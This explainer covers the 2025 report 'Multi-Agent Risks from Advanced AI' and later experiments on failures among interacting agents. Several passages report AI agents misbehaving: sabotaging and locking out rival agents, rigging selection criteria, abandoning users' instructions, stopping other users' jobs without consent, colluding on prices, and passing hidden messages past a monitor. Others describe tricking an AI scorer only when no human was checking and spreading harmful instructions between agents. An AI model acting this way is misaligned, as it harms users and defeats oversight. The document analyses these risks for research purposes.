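# The 2025 report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI"

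## What the report is and what it argues

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, is a technical report on the harm that can arise when many AI systems act on and adapt to one another. It was published in February 2025 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people. The report covers groups of systems, such as trading programs in one market, assistants that book and buy for different people, and software that advises opposing commanders, whereas most earlier AI safety research dealt with a single system, often instructed by a single person. Its 44 authors sort the possible failures into three kinds (miscoordination, conflict and collusion), name seven factors that can cause them, and propose research on each.

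### Origins and authorship

The project grew out of conversations in 2023 between researchers at the Foundation and members of the British government's AI taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute. That year the Foundation and Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, held a hackathon to collect demonstrations of multi-agent failure. Lausanne AI Alignment, which hosted one local venue, said in its notice *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL* that participants could become co-authors if their demonstrations fitted into the final report, which then had more than 35.

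In December 2023, the Foundation's research director, Lewis Hammond, presented an outline of the report in a talk also titled *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The outline already included the three kinds of failure, along with eight risk factors. The published report no longer lists the eighth, problems with training data, as a separate factor, and instead treats human data as one source of bad dispositions under selection pressures. The report was published fourteen months after the talk, on 19 February 2025. Its own experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were no longer new by then.

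The report has 44 authors in five grades: one lead author (Hammond), six organisers, twelve major contributors, twelve minor contributors and thirteen advisors. According to an appendix, each major contributor led or co-led a section, some minor contributors supplied little more than a single case study, and most advisors gave guidance on a few named sections. The authors are affiliated with thirty institutions, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI, but the title page carries a note that "authorship does not entail endorsement of all claims in the report", either by the individuals or by their employers. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the report as the agreed view of 44 experts, because it is closer to an edited volume with one editor.

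### Agents, principals and the games they play

Hammond and colleagues mostly use *agent* to mean an AI system that pursues goals with some autonomy, such as a program that books a holiday rather than just listing hotels. The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, in this case the traveller. A *multi-agent system* is a set of agents that interact and may adapt to one another.

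How such a system can fail depends first on how far the agents' interests overlap. In a *common-interest* setting, all the agents rank the possible outcomes identically. Two friends carrying a sofa down a staircase come close to this. Two runners who both want the gold medal do not, because each prefers a different winner. People rarely share an objective exactly, but a company can give the same goal to a hundred copies of one program.

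The *constant-sum* setting is at the other extreme. The payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess is the usual example. *Mixed-motive* settings lie between the two extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly clash. For example, the buyer and seller of a used car both gain from a sale but disagree about the price.

Most situations fall between pure conflict and pure common interest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the simplest games, in which two players each have two options. If each player ranks the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure opposition is even harder to construct with three players, because two of them can usually gain by joining forces against the third.

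The standard for judging outcomes in mixed-motive settings is the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Suppose two children each have a mixed bag of liquorice and toffee, and one likes only liquorice while the other likes only toffee. They start off the frontier because a trade would please both, and a full swap puts them on it. The frontier does not measure fairness, so if both children love toffee, the outcome in which one of them has all of it is also on the frontier.

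In a constant-sum game, every outcome is on the Pareto frontier because the total payoff is fixed, so one player can gain only if another loses. The classification has no entry for failed cooperation in such games because there is nothing to gain by cooperating.

### Why agents will spread and meet

The argument starts from competition. A system that acts on its own and adapts while in use has an advantage over one that stays fixed or waits for a human, so firms, armies and ordinary users will adopt it. Copying software is also cheap, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training one model over millions of instances. As people deploy these agents more widely, the agents will interact more often.

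Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had reached a similar conclusion, which they call the multiplicity thesis, by a different argument. If somebody builds one powerful system for one user, there will soon be several principals, because outsiders will want a share in controlling it and its creators may disagree over how to use it. There will soon be several systems too, because the creators can sell copies and rival groups will try to reproduce its abilities. On this view, a world with one AI and one overseer is not stable, even if that is the starting point.

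In 2025, groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare by the authors' account, though some already traded assets or recommended actions to military commanders. The Cooperative AI Foundation predicted in *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied publication, that large numbers of agents adapting to each other "will soon become the norm".

The first half of that prediction, that agents would become common, soon looked plausible. In July 2025, five months after publication, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers. It can browse websites and fill in forms for users.

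The second half, that the agents would adapt to each other, is harder to judge. People may subscribe to an agent without using it regularly, and an agent that orders shoes from an ordinary web shop is using a website rather than dealing with another agent. Millions of people could each have a busy assistant that hardly ever deals with other assistants. Higher user numbers make encounters between agents more likely, but don't measure how often they happen. Settling the matter would require counting the emails, bookings and sales that have an agent at both ends, and measuring how much those agents change their behaviour in response to each other.

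### Why faithful agents can produce a bad result

Hammond and colleagues argue that groups of AI agents create risks that safety work on individual systems will not remove. They give three reasons. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network. Agents can combine into a larger system with abilities or goals that none of them has alone. And alignment, which they define narrowly as making a system act on the values and preferences of its principal, does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

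The last of these is the least intuitive, and one of their own examples helps. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, leaving its user free to choose later and cancel the rest. Take two diners whose assistants can each book one table or all they can get, with invented payoffs in which a higher number is better (A's comes first):

| | B's assistant books one | B's assistant books all it can |
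|---|---|---|
| **A's assistant books one** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A's assistant books all it can** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better if A's assistant grabs everything, whether B's assistant books one table (4 against 3) or also grabs everything (2 against 1). The same is true for B. Two assistants that serve their users perfectly therefore leave them with 2 each, in a town that looks full all week, when both could have had 3. This result is off the Pareto frontier, even though neither assistant has malfunctioned. Making each assistant more loyal would not change it, but a booking deposit would, because it changes the payoffs for everyone.

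Hammond and colleagues write that capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. Game theory has cases that support this claim. In one version of the traveller's dilemma, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value between $2 and $100, to the cent. It pays both owners the lower figure, plus two cents for whoever named it and minus two cents for the other. If the figures match, both receive that amount. The owners' payoffs never differ by more than four cents, so their interests are almost identical. Yet from any matching pair of claims above the minimum, an owner who undercuts by one cent loses that cent but earns a two-cent bonus. The only stable pair of claims is therefore $2 and $2, although both owners could have had $100. The example shows what can happen between agents that follow this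 reasoning to its end, but how often real systems would do so is an empirical question.

The argument depends heavily on what *alignment* means. If a diner cares about other diners, a faithful assistant will book only one table. Some writers use the term more broadly, to mean that a system does what is good and not merely what its principal prefers, which narrows the gap between alignment and cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between a principal and a machine, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one among several principals whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem completely would still leave the horizontal one. Hammond and colleagues concede that agents loyal to their principals can do less to improve matters when those principals are bitterly opposed.

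### How neglected the problem is

Finally, the authors argue that too little work addresses these risks. They attribute this to multi-agent systems having been rare or confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses, and to the simpler problem of making a single system safe being itself unsolved. They do not measure the neglect, and taken broadly the claim would be wrong, since computer scientists have studied multi-agent systems for decades. It is more plausible for AI safety in particular, and for mixed-motive settings. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues found that papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers, though this estimate was based on a rough keyword search.

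The neglect of this work matters only if the work has to be done early. Critch and Krueger present both sides of that question. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and argue that people may be able to govern many AI systems the same way, through ordinary diplomacy and without special technical preparation. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms caused the stock market to plunge suddenly. Critch and Krueger don't say who is right, but argue for preparing as a precaution. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" needs a similar argument for urgency, because it acknowledges that most of the risks it describes had not yet emerged.

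### Scope and evidence

The report excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. It therefore excludes alignment itself, as a problem to solve one system at a time. The boundary is not always clear. In one of the report's experiments, a language model learns to trick another model that scores its work, which looks much like the reward gaming long familiar from single systems.

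The authors also admit that they "almost entirely neglect" the benefits of multi-agent systems. They list several, including greater robustness, help with human cooperation, new approaches to single-agent safety and a wider spread of AI's gains. A list of dangers can reasonably leave these out, but readers therefore cannot use the report to decide whether a society with many interacting agents would be better or worse off on balance.

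The report presents its evidence in thirteen numbered case studies. Three are historical: price-setting algorithms at German petrol stations, the 2010 flash crash, and "dead hand" systems for automated military retaliation. Seven come from earlier papers, on military escalation, shared resources, hidden messages between language models, market manipulation, attacks that spread from agent to agent, the failure of cooperation to evolve, and the combination of individually safe models for harmful ends. The authors ran the remaining three themselves, where they found no historical example or published result: one on driving conventions, one on news stories that lose accuracy as models rewrite them, and one on tricking a scorer.

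The three historical cases are real events, but they involve fairly simple automation. The other ten involve learning systems, many of them language models, in experiments and simulations. None of the thirteen cases shows advanced agents harming people by interacting with each other in ordinary use, a gap that was hard to avoid in February 2025.

### What it added to earlier work

The report names Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) as its closest predecessor. Manheim complained that safety researchers paid little attention to multi-agent failures. He describes five, from accidental steering to the hijacking of another agent's goals, and traces them all to over-optimisation, in which an agent pursues a measurable proxy for its real goal and the two diverge as it optimises harder.

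In the simplest model, each agent *i* can push a shared quantity by an amount αᵢ. Every αᵢ is below some threshold *a*, so no agent can do damage alone. But their sum exceeds *a*, and beyond that point further pushing harms the goal it used to serve. For example, farmers may each pump a harmless amount of water from a coastal aquifer but together draw in the sea. The model describes some real risks, but it does not cover the restaurant case, where each assistant measures its user's interest correctly and the outcome is still bad. Hammond and colleagues say more generally that not every risk factor fits this lens, and they draw on complex systems and computer security as well as game theory.

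Critch and Krueger wrote about human extinction and organised their agenda by the number of people delegating a task and the number of systems receiving it. The 2025 report also covers many people delegating to many systems, but looks for concrete examples on a smaller scale. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on avoiding conflict between very powerful systems and describes research directions more than the risks behind them. Clifton later became one of the 2025 report's organisers.

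Much of the report's vocabulary comes from Dafoe and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2025 report. They studied the abilities agents need to cooperate, such as understanding one another and making binding promises. Hammond and colleagues instead study the mechanisms by which cooperation fails. They also present their treatment of unwanted cooperation as a departure from the earlier agendas. This slightly overstates its novelty, because Dafoe and colleagues had included a short section on collusion, with price-fixing algorithms among the examples. The 2025 report was new in treating unwanted cooperation as equal in standing to the other two kinds of failure.

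## Three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed. When people want cooperation, a failure to cooperate is *miscoordination* if the agents share one objective and *conflict* if their objectives only partly overlap. When people want the agents to compete, as sellers in a market should, cooperation between them is *collusion*.

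### One table, two failures

The same payoffs can describe conflict or collusion, depending on who else is affected. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate with the other or to "defect" by grabbing what they can. A's payoff comes first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the restaurant bookings. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents both defect and end up with 1 each.

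Suppose two agents run fishing boats on the same lake. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both keep their catch small, but only 1 if both overfish and empty the lake. Both would prefer the first outcome, so the second lies off the Pareto frontier and is a conflict in the report's sense, even if the agents never quarrel. The term covers wars and lawsuits, as well as any other outcome that every party would exchange for another achievable one.

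If the agents set prices for two shops, cooperating means keeping prices high. The outcome 1, 1 is then ordinary competition, and 3, 3 is the failure because customers pay more. The payoffs are the same as before, but the table leaves out the customers. Adding them as a third player would not show which outcome is the failure, since the shops prefer high prices and the customers prefer low ones, so neither outcome is better for everyone. Calling 3, 3 collusion requires deciding that the customers' loss matters more than the shops' gain.

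The outcome 5, 0 is on the Pareto frontier because every other cell in the table leaves A worse off. An agent that takes everything from its partner has therefore not caused a conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, yet their list of examples puts coercion and extortion under conflict. If a blackmail victim pays immediately, money changes hands but none is wasted, so the definition covers blackmail only if the blackmailer carries out the threat or one side spends resources on attack or defence.

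### Miscoordination

Two cars approach each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both drivers keep left or both keep right, and crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Neither driver prefers a side or can gain by tricking the other, so they only need to choose the same side. In a common-interest setting like this one, the agents share a best result, and miscoordination is how far they fall short of it.

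Training each agent well by itself does not solve this problem. In a two-player constant-sum game such as chess, some strategy guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so a developer can look for it without knowing who the opponent will be. Driving on the left offers no such guarantee, because it is safe only if other drivers do the same.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A second model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. This result was nearly inevitable, because the researchers had taught the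 copies opposite rules and given them no chance to agree on one. Still, it shows that adapting a model to local conditions can break coordination that the original model managed well.

Agents that can communicate can avoid miscoordination by having one announce what it will do and the others follow, since none of them gains by lying or deviating. Hammond and colleagues therefore predict that miscoordination will tend to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, except where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which greater capability may make worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives lead them away from the outcome people want.

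Newer experiments partly support the first half of this prediction. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, but each agent also has private facts that should change the decision. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, while groups running other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, so even the Mythos 5 groups lost some accuracy by having to pool their information.

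Results from a larger shared project are more ambiguous. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours, with a discussion forum and a shared codebase. Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), but closed few of them. Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files, so some of the apparent progress in coordination came from avoiding the need to coordinate. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, both shared files and merged their work. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

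### Conflict

For conflict over a shared resource, the report relies on an experiment from *Cooperate or Collapse* by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024). In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left behind grow back to 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions, about grazing land and river pollution, use the same arithmetic.

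Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models and counted how often the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 53.3% of runs, which the 2025 report rounds up to 54%. The rate was 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus, only 6.7% for GPT-4, and zero for at least eight models.

Hammond and colleagues explain such collapses as a spiral, in which one agent takes too much and the others respond by taking more. This cannot explain every collapse, because several of the weaker models regularly exhausted the resource in the first month, before any agent had seen another's catch. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of greed. When they added a reminder of what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted significantly longer. Much of this conflict therefore came from poor planning, and more capable models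 did better, the opposite of what Hammond and colleagues feared. Incentives still mattered. When Piatti and colleagues introduced a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%.

The military case study has higher stakes but is harder to interpret. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had agents running the same model control eight simulated nations. On each of 14 simulated days, the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models and three starting scenarios: neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation, even in the neutral scenario. The nations tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

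Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of their instructions to the models probably affected the results. One of the five models, GPT-4-Base, lacked the safety training that companies give models before release. And because the study scored how severe each nation's actions were, it did not directly test whether another outcome would have left every nation better off. Such an outcome usually exists in an arms race, but calling these results conflict in the report's sense requires inferring that one existed here.

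The models in both studies are now old. In 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of a newer model access to the same server and told each to rewrite one program in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times per model. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

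How these fights ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of capability. The truces seem to count against the prediction that capability worsens conflict, but agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

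A truce was not always a fair settlement. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to keep whichever version of the program performed best. In one run, the agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The others accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. This outcome may well lie on the Pareto frontier, but an immediate lockout may too, since giving way would leave the winner worse off. The report's definition of conflict does not distinguish between the two outcomes.

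### When each user has an agent

Agents with different users can also fail for reasons that have little to do with opposed interests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four simulated environments, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The teams did worse overall in all four environments, even when their agents could exchange messages.

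The table gives average results for two Claude models in three of the environments. In the first, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers' agents compete to get changes approved before a deadline. Scores in these two are percentages of the best achievable value. In the third, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a full clinic. A run succeeds for a patient if the agents book that patient in time and rebook whoever gave up the slot.

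| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, a group orders food together or books a trip, and one user makes a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

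Many of the causes were ordinary. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, somebody sent the special request to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues then took failed Opus 5 runs and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73% of them, compared with 46% when they only reran the scenario. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking and following up raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's.

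These cases are difficult to place in the report's classification. The users want different things, so a shortfall should count as conflict, but unread messages and unclear responsibility are typical of miscoordination. The scores also don't measure distance from the Pareto frontier, because they add up value or success across users. One user can do very well even when the total is low, and users can be treated unfairly even when it is high. In the computing environment, agents running OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. Opus 5 agents never did this, according to a Claude model that judged consent, but the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

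The results count against the prediction that more capable models will stop miscoordinating. The researchers chose tasks that current models could handle individually, and the agents could talk to each other, but the agents still failed to act on what they knew. Which model did better also depended on the environment. Opus 5 teams did better than Sonnet 5 teams with the computing budget. But at the clinic, when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, Sonnet 5's team succeeded 85.2% of the time and Opus 5's 71.1%.

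### Collusion

AI systems can collude without breaking the law or intending to, since competition law may not yet cover what they do and a simple pricing program may not have intentions. Hammond and colleagues' main real-world example is the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They report that adopting the software raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with two.

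Those figures come from a 2020 draft, and the 28% applies only where both stations adopted the software. The final study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, confirms the pattern, finding that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a 2023 article of the same title, Clark and Ershov, who both worked on that study, put the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% where every station in a two- or three-station market adopted. These estimates are larger than the draft's, but the 28% and 40% are not exactly comparable because the 28% excluded markets with three stations.

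The researchers couldn't see directly which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such signs appeared within four weeks. Stations that adopt may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to estimate the effect of the software itself.

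Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised margins at petrol stations with local competitors, but not at those without. If the software had only predicted demand better, both groups should have gained. Where all stations adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which removes the reward for cutting. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it does not show how. The researchers could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product, or whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or merely reacted quickly.

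Language models can reach the same result with much less practice. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. Customers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should drive prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also classes as collusion. How far prices stay above cost is better evidence of collusion than whether they are identical, because perfect competition would also produce identical prices.

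Collusion also threatens safety methods that use one AI system to check another, because these fail if the two systems work together. In the report's fifth case study, language models passed hidden messages to each other while another model monitored them, and stronger models succeeded more often. Of the case studies, this one most clearly supports the prediction that greater capability could worsen collusion.

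Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building AI from many specialised services rather than a single general agent, is more optimistic about collusion. According to Hammond and colleagues, he argues that developers can prevent it fairly easily by restricting how systems communicate and by varying their designs, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few researchers have tested whether safety methods withstand collusion. That has begun to change with work such as *Colosseum* (2026), which audits groups of cooperating agents for collusion.

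Anthropic's pricing experiment is relevant to only part of Drexler's proposal. It suggests that closing private channels is not enough when agents can observe each other's actions. But the sellers had the same objective and were all versions of Claude, so the experiment is weak evidence about groups of deliberately different systems. Blocking every channel may also be difficult. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, copies of Mythos 5 in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

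## Seven factors that can lead to these failures

Hammond and colleagues list seven *risk factors* to explain why miscoordination, conflict and collusion occur. These are mechanisms that can produce failures largely regardless of the agents' exact incentives. The factors overlap. In a single dispute, private information may start the conflict, rapid reactions may escalate it, and a lack of trust may prevent a settlement. Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

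### Information asymmetries

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a joint decision knows something relevant that another does not. The economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show in 1970 how this can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are bad, with these invented values:

| | Worth to its owner | Worth to a buyer |
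|---|---|---|
| **Good car** | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| **Bad car** | $3,000 | $4,000 |

Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But a buyer who cannot judge quality will pay at most the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars value them at $8,000, so they refuse to sell. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are left, they pay no more than $4,000. Each unsold good car wastes a possible gain of $2,000, which makes this a conflict in the report's broad sense. The owner of a good car cannot solve the problem by describing the car truthfully, because the owner of a bad car would give the same description.

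More capable agents may face the same difficulty. An agent that doesn't know the other side's limit can demand more and risk a refusal, or demand less and give up part of the gain. So some deals fail even though both sides would have accepted them. Hammond and colleagues do not expect progress in AI alone to remove these failures, or conflict in general.

Agents can also profit by misleading others. In the sixth case study, Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained a trading agent to maximise profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a figure that other traders use to judge the market. Detection can reduce the harm even when it doesn't catch the deceptive agent. Wang and Wellman (2020) found that a deceptive trader could adapt to evade improving detectors, but its deception then worked less well, much as a spam email becomes less persuasive when odd spellings get it past a filter.

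### Network effects

Network effects arise from how agents are connected and can turn a tolerable local error into a serious one. In the seventh case study, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions again after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

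If each rewrite preserves the same fraction *r* of the correct answers, then 96% × *r*⁸ ≈ 60%, which gives *r* ≈ 0.94. Each rewrite loses roughly 6% of what remained. An editor who checked one rewrite might accept that loss, but eight rewrites lose more than a third of the correct answers.

The case study's title refers to the spread of "falsities and bias", but the experiment is better evidence of lost information than of invented facts, because a wrong answer may only mean that a rewrite left out a detail. The experiment also tests a simple chain, and one model rewriting its own text eight times would probably produce a similar decline, so the result is close to the single-system risks that the report excludes.

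Networks can also fail because their agents share a flaw. Suppose ten agents check an invoice, and each misses a certain kind of fraud 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten run the same model and make the same mistakes, they all miss it 1% of the time, so ten checks are no better than one. Hammond and colleagues think such correlated failures are likely because leading models are expensive to train, so many agents will depend on a few similar models.

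### Selection pressures

Training strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. Developers and customers then choose which agents to keep, copy or replace. Over time, these choices can favour a disposition that nobody wanted.

Suppose a developer tests two agents together and keeps the one that earns more. One agent can choose between an action that earns both agents 3 and an action that earns it 2 and its rival nothing. The second action leaves both worse off, but the agent that chooses it earns more than its rival, so the developer keeps that agent. Selecting agents by rank can therefore reward spite even when selecting them by how much they earn would not.

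In the ninth case study, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) placed populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents in a repeated social dilemma, where selfish choices hurt the group. Later generations could inherit successful strategies from earlier ones. According to Hammond and colleagues, the Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini populations fluctuated and often fell below 60%.

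These figures describe models from 2024, not the current models with the same brand names. The accompanying chart plots agents' final resources, not cooperation rates, and covers only five runs per model. The case study's heading, "Cooperation Fails to Culturally Evolve among LLM Agents", fits two of the three populations better than the third. The contrast between the populations is the more useful result, because it suggests the same pressure can have different effects depending on the model's initial disposition.

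Competition can also produce new abilities. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek (Baker et al., 2019), agents learned to use tools and cooperate as each side adapted to the other. Agents could learn to exploit people or other agents in the same way, even if no developer intended it.

### Destabilising dynamics

When agents adapt to each other, one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, two online booksellers might set their prices automatically. One has no copy in stock and charges 25% more than its rival, planning to buy the rival's copy if an order arrives. The rival charges 1% less than the first seller. Each round of updates multiplies prices by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, so after 20 rounds the book costs about 70 times as much. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they form a *feedback loop* that raises the price regardless of the book's value.

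The tenth case study is the 2010 flash crash, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Hammond and colleagues introduce the crash as an example of a feedback loop between trading algorithms, but add that later research did not find that high-frequency algorithms caused it. The algorithms contributed by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The crash is therefore better evidence that fast automated systems can amplify a shock than that they can start one. Their speed also gives people less time to understand what is happening and intervene.

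Groups of agents can show other unstable patterns besides feedback loops. Two agents learning rock-paper-scissors can *cycle* from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock as each adapts to the other. In a *chaotic* system, a tiny difference at the start can lead to a completely different outcome, which makes long-range prediction impossible in practice. A *phase transition* is an abrupt change in the whole system after a small change in one condition, such as how often agents try unfamiliar actions. Researchers have found all of these patterns in models of multi-agent learning, and chaos can become more common as the number of agents grows. But most of this work uses small, abstract games, and according to the report, there were no known cases of chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of the time.

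### Commitment and trust

Agents often need to trust each other before they can cooperate. A *credible commitment* helps because others believe that the agent making it couldn't break it, or would be worse off for doing so. Without one, even parties that would prefer peace may fight. The report cites the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power contributed to the First World War, because Russia had no way to bind itself not to use that power later.

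The ability to make binding promises also helps people who make threats. A ransomware victim is more likely to pay if the criminal can guarantee to restore the files, so a tool that makes promises trustworthy could make extortion more profitable. The eleventh case study is Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", a system that the Soviet Union developed to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. The guarantee removes an enemy's hope of escaping retaliation by killing the leaders first, but there would be little chance of recalling a mistaken launch.

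A threat may be more credible when no human can cancel it, which gives governments and companies a reason to delegate the decision to a machine. Leaving a person in charge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. The report places this example beside Perimeter, but it shows excessive trust in automation more than the danger of commitment, since nobody was using the missile system to make a promise or threat.

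### Multi-agent security

Security risks grow when attackers can use many agents together, or when an attack on one agent can spread to others. Splitting a harmful project between agents can make each part look harmless and make it harder to tell who was responsible. Even an agent that serves its user faithfully gives attackers another way to reach that user's information or money.

Three of the report's case studies illustrate these risks. In case study 8, researchers showed that harmful instructions could spread from one agent through a simulated network of up to a million agents. In case study 12, individual models succeeded at a harmful programming task less than 3% of the time, but two models combined succeeded 43% of the time. In case study 13, a model had its work scored by another model and tricked it in about 4% of cases, but never tried to when told that a human would do the scoring.

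### Emergent agency

*Emergent agency* means goals or capabilities that a group has but none of its members has alone. A termite colony can build a mound that a single termite may be unable to build. Hammond and colleagues suggest that limited AI systems could combine in a similar way. For example, one system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third synthesise chemicals. Together they could run a research programme that none could run separately.

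Goals are harder to identify than capabilities. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the report attributes a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In one hypothetical example, moderation bots on a social network each try only to increase engagement or filter content that users dislike, but together they might steadily shift users' political views. An observer might predict the bots' effects better by treating the group as trying to change those views than by studying each bot separately.

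This standard is quite permissive. New roads often fill with traffic, but it would be odd to conclude that drivers collectively want congestion. A stricter test is whether the group finds another way to reach the same result when the first is blocked. The case for a group-level goal would be stronger if the network's owner stopped the bots from promoting political posts and they began to shift opinion by other means.

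The report had little evidence on emergent agency. A footnote acknowledges that its section on this factor is the only one without a case study. The authors knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of collective agency that posed an obvious risk. They knew of simple robots, inspired by termites, that could build large structures without central control.

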